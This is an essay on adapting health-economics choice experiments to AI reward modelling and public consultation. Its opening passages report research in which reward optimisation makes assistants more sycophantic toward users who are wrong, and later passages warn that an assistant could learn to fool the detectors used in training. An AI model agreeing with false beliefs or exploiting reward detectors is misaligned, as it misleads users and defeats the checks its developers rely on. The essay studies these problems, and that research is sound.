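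Shapira and colleagues derived the general form of this result and tested it on questions in which the user was wrong. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement on these questions as the number of answers grew, and less on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had. The assistant was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

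The usual safeguard is to penalize moving away from the starting model, which amounts to keeping β low, but this limits improvements as well as damage. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) instead stop training early, based on a limit on how wrong the reward could be. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to keep agreement with false beliefs at its original level. In the example above, the right deduction is 0.5. This requires a reliable detector of agreement during training, and the assistant could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained an assistant this way.

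A reward model's accuracy on stored comparisons poorly predicts how well it will hold up under optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the highest score on a standard benchmark produced the weakest assistant.

Health economists seldom optimise this hard. A committee choosing among 20 treatments searches far fewer options than an AI developer does, and nobody created those treatments to score well on the survey. The committee also sees other evidence and can reject a strange result. The heart transplant study described earlier is closer to AI training, because a computer searched for an allocation policy that scored well under people's average weights. Anything missing from the study's list of six outcomes could get worse without lowering the policy's score.

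## Which health-economics designs could AI training adopt, and where would they fail?

A discrete choice experiment could avoid much of the trouble with pairwise data, because the developer would decide in advance how the answers differ. The method looks practical for a narrow question with a few attributes, but much less practical for the full range of questions an assistant might be asked.

### A design for medical conversations

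Suppose a developer wants to know how an assistant should weigh candour, reassurance, respect for the user's choice and caution. A man writes that his blood-pressure tablets make him tired and asks whether he can stop taking them. The developer varies the answers as follows:

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Leaves out the risk of a stroke | Says that the risk would rise | Gives the risk in numbers |
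| Reassurance | None | One sentence | A paragraph |
| Respect for choice | Tells him to keep taking the tablets | Sets out the options and recommends one | Sets out the options and leaves the choice to him |
| Caution | Doesn't mention a doctor | Advises him to see a doctor before stopping | Declines to advise and refers him to a doctor |

Each level describes something the answer does, rather than giving it a label such as "very candid". Four attributes with three levels each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 profiles and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs. The analyst sets the weight of each attribute's first level to zero and estimates weights for the other two, which gives eight weights. These are main effects, meaning that each level adds the same amount whatever the levels of the other attributes.

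A D-efficient design might use 36 of the pairs, in three blocks of 12. If 200 people each complete one block, the developer gets 2,400 comparisons, or about 67 per pair. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the labour would cost about $3,100. If each response in a pair is 150 words long, each person reads 3,600 words, which takes about 15 minutes.

### How many people are enough?

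Health economists often use a rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme:

N = 500c / (ta)

Here N is the minimum number of people, c the largest number of levels of any attribute, t the number of tasks per person and a the number of options per task. For this design, N is 500 × 3 / (12 × 2) = 62.5, so the developer needs at least 63 people. Together, 63 people see 1,512 answers, a third of which have any given level, so the rule amounts to showing each level about 500 times. According to *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, Orme meant the result as a minimum and advised researchers to at least double it, which here would mean 125 people.

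The rule doesn't account for how the options are paired. If both answers in every pair had the same level of candour, each level would still appear 500 times, but the survey couldn't measure how much respondents value candour. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of Italian medical students' job choices, notes that a survey's precision also depends on factors such as the true weights, the amount of random error, the statistical model and how respondents divide into subgroups.

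A better approach is to calculate the standard errors. In the best case, the two answers always differ on every attribute and people split evenly, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. The variance of each weight is then 8 divided by the number of answers. The standard error is 0.10 with 63 people and 0.06 with 200. A weight of 0.2, which turns an even split into 55–45, would be hard to tell from zero with 63 people but fairly clear with 200. If the developer recruits 100 patients and 100 doctors to see whether they differ, the standard error of the difference is 0.12, so the survey would probably miss a difference of 0.2. Real standard errors would be larger, because people don't split evenly on every pair and each person's answers tend to be similar.

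*Assessing preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) delivery services via online pharmacies*, the plan for a Kenyan study, used this approach. The researchers calculated standard errors for samples of 200 to 500 people answering 6 to 10 tasks each. Gains in precision diminished above 350 people, and the researchers chose a sample of 400 with eight tasks each.

### Writing texts to match the profiles

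In a health survey, respondents would see the four attributes as a list. For AI training, they should probably read full answers, since that is what users read. A language model can write these answers from the profiles. The developer should ask for several versions of each answer, so that one clumsy sentence doesn't lower the estimated value of an attribute level. Three versions for each of up to 72 profiles would be at most 216 texts.

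Someone then has to check that readers notice the intended differences, and counting particular words or phrases is not an adequate check. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. They built a text measure for each attribute, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The number of cautionary phrases had almost no relation to how safe people thought a response was. The density of names and numbers had almost no relation to how factual people found a response, although they did find longer responses more factual.

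The developer should therefore ask readers who haven't seen the profiles to say which level of each attribute a text has. If they can't tell a text that leaves the choice to the man from one that recommends an option, the developer has to rewrite the text. Chen and colleagues offer some support for relying on readers. People who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it, but there was no such pattern on average when the attribute was measured from the text. Those perceptions described whole models, though, not individual answers.

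Rewriting can also improve a text in unplanned ways. *CoVal*, an OpenAI study of public judgments (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), controlled for this. The researchers had a language model revise the answer people had ranked highest up to three times, each time to satisfy one more criterion that participants had supported. They also made a control version with the same number of revisions, aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. A developer could include such a control to find out how much of a preference comes from the extra editing.

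### Three ways to use the weights

The most direct use is to add the weights to the reward during training:

total reward = existing reward + λ × survey score

An answer's survey score is the sum of the weights for its levels, and λ multiplies that score before it is added to the existing reward. Suppose people give a weight of 0.6 to saying that the risk would rise, 0.5 to one sentence of reassurance and 0.4 to a paragraph of it. An answer that gives a paragraph of reassurance but omits the risk scores 0.4, and a franker one that states the risk and adds one sentence of reassurance scores 1.1. If the existing reward model gives them 1.4 and 1.0, the franker answer gets the higher total only when λ is above 0.57. The survey can't be used to set λ, because the two scores have different units. The existing reward already includes something for reassurance, so adding the survey score partly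 counts it twice. Training would also need an automatic detector of the levels, which the assistant could learn to fool.

A second use is to inform written principles. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, and says the company may add guidelines on matters such as medical advice. A survey could show whether the public agrees with a guideline such as "mention a serious risk even if the answer becomes less comforting". The ratios of the weights would be enough for this. People could also read and dispute the resulting principle.

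Models may not follow such a principle closely, however. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied four language models on four stylised diagnosis tasks. They asked each model how likely an illness was and, separately, whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit model to find what weights on the possible outcomes would explain the decisions. For example, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeds 20%, ignoring the option to defer. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them had trouble describing the weights implied by their own decisions and adopting other weights specified in a prompt. So prompting a model to "weigh candour 1.2 times as much as reassurance" would probably not work well.

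The third use is to test an existing reward model, which seems the safest place to start because no assistant is trained to score well on the survey. The developer has the reward model score the same texts that people compared, and estimates its weights from the differences between scores. Suppose people's weights are 0.6 for mentioning the risk and 0.5 for a sentence of reassurance, while the reward model's are 0.3 and 1.5. Relative to mentioning the risk, the reward model then gives reassurance six times as much weight as people do. The comparison uses only ratios, so the units don't matter. If the test finds a fault, the developer can collect more comparisons about that trade-off, perhaps with the active selection methods described earlier.

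### Where the design breaks down

Some combinations of attributes are impossible in free text. An answer that declines to advise the man can't also tell him to keep taking his tablets or recommend an option. That rules out 18 of the 81 profiles. The developer can drop them, but then every answer that declines to advise also leaves the choice to the user, which makes it harder to separate the weights for caution and respect.

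Length causes a similar problem. It had the strongest link with ratings of any feature Chen and colleagues measured in the PRISM data, although the survey of priorities did not cover it. A typical increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the response. In the medical design, adding a paragraph of reassurance either makes the answer longer or displaces other content. The developer could make length a fifth attribute, which raises the number of profiles to 243 and the number of weights to ten, but participants would still have to read the long versions.

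The value of one attribute can also depend on another. Reassurance may be welcome in an answer that mentions the risk but misleading in one that doesn't. Suppose a sentence of reassurance adds 0.5 at the two higher levels of candour and subtracts 0.5 at the lowest, where the answer leaves out the risk. A model with only main effects would estimate the average, about +0.17, and so reward the assistant for reassuring people even when it leaves out the risk. Allowing every pair of attributes to interact adds 24 weights to the original eight. Showing each combination of two levels 500 times would take 188 people instead of 63, and the developer would have to choose which answers to pair with these interactions in mind.

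Weights from one setting may be wrong in another. A man who is tired of taking his tablets may want different things from a woman who has just found a lump. Chen and colleagues found that in conversations about controversial topics, people gave more weight to length, penalised refusals less and cared less about whether the response followed the prompt closely. Estimating separate weights for ten medical settings would take 24,000 answers. A hierarchical model could reduce this number by assuming that the settings resemble one another, but it would then do worst for the most unusual setting, where mistakes may be most serious.

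No list of settings will cover everything. The man might mention that he has been giving his tablets to his mother, or hint that he doesn't care whether he has a stroke. None of the four attributes covers either case, but a model based only on their weights would still produce a score. This is a good reason to keep a general reward model, written rules for emergencies and human reviewers alongside the survey. Respondents in the heart transplant study were asked about the results of a whole system, which avoided the problem, but the results of millions of conversations are much harder to list and predict than those of an organ allocation policy.

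### Language models as a first guess

A language model could answer the 2,400 questions for a few dollars. Whether its answers are good enough depends on how the developer plans to use them.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six published political science studies with language models as respondents. The studies covered subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. All were conjoint experiments, which vary attributes in the same way as a discrete choice experiment. For each person in the original data, the researchers gave a model that person's demographic details and the same options. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

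In every study, the models chose options with each attribute level about as often as people did. They usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right but were much worse at estimating its size. Effects were measured as changes in the chance of being chosen, and the typical error often exceeded 5 percentage points, the median effect size in well-known experiments. Estimates of differences between subgroups were even less reliable. No model predicted individual people's choices well enough to pass the researchers' test, and changing the model often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would. The models may have seen the published results in training, so they could do worse on a new question. All five models are well behind current ones, which might do better.

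These results support using language models to plan a survey. Wrong provisional weights can make a D-efficient design much less precise, but they don't in themselves bias its results. A developer could therefore ask a model whether each weight is positive or negative, assume a wide range of sizes for the weights in a Bayesian design, and correct both the signs and the sizes after the first 50 people respond. Hung and colleagues also suggest that simulating pilots is a reasonable use of models. Models can't replace the interviews in which people say what matters to them, because they answer only about the attributes they are given.

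### Correcting a model's answers with a human sample

A more ambitious plan is to combine human and model labels, using the human labels to correct the model's errors. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the franker answer across 2,000 pairs. A language model labels all of them and picks the franker answer in 70%. People judge a random 200 of the pairs and prefer the franker answer in 62%, while the model picks it in 71% of those pairs. The model's figure is 9 points too high on the pairs people judged, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 70 − 9 = 61%.

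This removes the model's average bias whatever caused it, provided the 200 pairs are a random sample. But it saves human labels only if the model agrees with people on most individual pairs:

| Pairs on which model and person agree | What the 200 human answers are worth after correction |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 510 human answers |
| 80% | About 245 |
| 70% | About 160 |

In the last row, the developer would have done better to ignore the model, because its disagreements with people add more noise than its answers remove. Giving the model's answers less weight avoids that loss, but even with the best weight, combining them with the 200 human answers would be only as informative as having about 225 human answers.

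Agreement of 80% or 90% is plausible for simple questions of helpfulness but unlikely for close moral questions. In one study described earlier, people repeated their own verdicts only 68% of the time, and that inconsistency limits how reliably anyone can predict their choices. The correction therefore saves the most human judgments where people already agree and the fewest on contested values. The developer also needs a separate correction for each group of interest, since a model can be right on average but wrong about a particular group, such as nurses.

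### Language models as substitutes

A good average can mislead, as estimates of the value of travel time show. This value is the amount people would pay to save an hour of travel, and planners use it to decide whether a road is worth building. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) gave GPT-4o a choice task from a 2001 study of people, asking it to rank 13 options for a car journey that differed in price, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. They varied the traveller's income, sex, age, education and reason for travelling, and collected 60 rankings for each combination.

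The average value of an hour of travel time in GPT-4o's answers was $7.92, within the inflation-adjusted human range of $6.02 to $10.56. As with people, the value was higher for richer travellers and for business trips. But raising the traveller's wage from $15 to $50 an hour raised the value by only 30%, from $6.74 to $8.77. For travellers earning $15, the value was 45% of their hourly wage, compared with 14% to 26% in the human study. GPT-4o's values also differed less between business trips, commuting and other journeys than values in studies of people do.

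GPT-4o's answer might have satisfied a planner who needed one national figure, but it would have misled one who wanted to know whether a toll would hurt poor drivers. AI developers also often need to know how groups differ. A medical assistant, for example, has to suit frightened, expert and elderly users, and simulated users would probably seem more alike than real ones. If the model supplying the answers came from the same family as the assistant, its answers might also reward the assistant's faults.

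People might still accept a model that speaks for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) describes AI agents that each deliberate about AI policy on behalf of one person. In a study of 746 people, participants preferred these agents to giving their views to a single AI model. Most preferred taking part themselves, though the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single model and taking part directly. The agents did move policies towards their person's preferences, but those told to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence. People found the process fairly acceptable, but this doesn't show that an agent would choose as its person would.

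### How developers consult the public now

AI companies have asked the public several times how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own, which produced a *Public constitution* (Anthropic, 2023). Voting on rules separately shows which ones are popular, but not which should take priority when two conflict.

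For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model then proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

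OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, "without weighing tradeoffs between principles". It gives the example of erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance. The company also didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

*CoVal* used the same prompts and came closer to a list of attributes. After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, the criteria included citing evidence from real pilots and not implying that poor people are lazy. For each criterion an answer satisfies, it earns the average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average adds 6 × 2 = 12 points, while one that a single person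 wrote and rated at 8 adds 8. The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. They also made a short version with up to four compatible, equally weighted criteria per prompt.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, some of them new to the project, using new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's overall ranking of a pair more often, about 75% of the time, probably because averaging removes much of the individual disagreement. The team also used the criteria to compare models and identify which behaviours separated two models on a given prompt. An internal version of GPT-5 that more often complied with harmful requests scored lowest.

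A health economist would see *CoVal* as a good first stage of a choice experiment. It collects what people care about in their own words, from more participants than most focus groups could include. But its ratings from −10 to 10 have the usual problems of response scales, and people can exaggerate without giving anything up. Someone can give 10 to both thorough detail and brevity. The second stage would take the most common criteria for a type of prompt, vary them independently and make people choose between the resulting combinations.

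In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI more generally. Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17 and rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Curing diseases was the most common hope (48%), and job loss the most common worry (64%). Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% put prioritising safety over growth among their top three answers. None of the reported questions asked how much growth respondents would give up, or how many years' delay in a cure they would accept, for a given gain in safety. The sample is large enough to estimate opinion in individual states, but asking more people the same questions would not measure these trade-offs.

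None of these exercises, as the companies describe them, was a discrete choice experiment. Academic researchers have run at least one on a related subject. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the method to measure which ethical principles users prefer in AI systems. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback of this kind, and adding trade-off questions to the next round would be an easy way to try the method.

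### The objection that preferences are not values

Some critics would reject the whole approach. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised what they call the preferentist view of alignment. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, summarise its three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that aligning AI with preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

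Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant. These percentages are rough, since pairs of readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also probably overstates how common the preference approach is in alignment research, because it came from papers citing four influential works, three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback. The review is still convincing evidence that much of the field trains on choices without explaining what the choices are supposed to measure.

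Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences don't record the reasons behind them. A person who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same in both cases. Choices can also reflect addiction or a passing fad. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the data show only a difference in taste, although each group may have arguments that could persuade the other. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which would represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values, but describes them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

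Health economists can answer part of this. A designed experiment can separate a preference for candour from a preference for long answers, which clicks on chatbot replies often can't. Interviews beforehand can let people help choose the attributes, and follow-up questions can record why they chose as they did. The dialogue systems described earlier also let people revise their views as they explain them.

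Edelman and colleagues anticipate some of this reply. They point out that a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing a few already requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that it might show in a choice between telling the truth and being kind. They are right, and the table of four attributes above is such a theory. But researchers have to publish the table, so a nurse who thinks it leaves out the patient's family can say so. It is much harder to criticise the theory behind a set of unlabelled comparisons.

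Stated reasons also have limits as evidence. Chen and colleagues found that people's stated reasons for choosing a response reflected how they perceived it more than its measurable features. People may sincerely say that they chose an answer for its accuracy when its length made it seem accurate. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an experiment found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better by making choices than by writing prompts, and as few as two choices predicted as much as a prompt did. Many participants misjudged which method worked better and picked the less accurate one. It therefore seems best to collect both choices and reasons, using the choices to predict what people will accept and the reasons to interpret it.

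The reply fails for people who refuse to make trade-offs. Suppose a respondent believes that an assistant must never hide a serious risk from a patient. She will choose the more candid answer every time, and the logit model will give candour a very large weight, as if enough reassurance could still outweigh it. Someone who only has a strong preference for candour might give the same answers. Asking both of them why would reveal the difference, but a weighted sum cannot represent it. A developer who wanted to respect the first respondent's view would have to write it down as a rule and then decide whether the rule should bind the assistant when other people disagree, which the survey would not settle.
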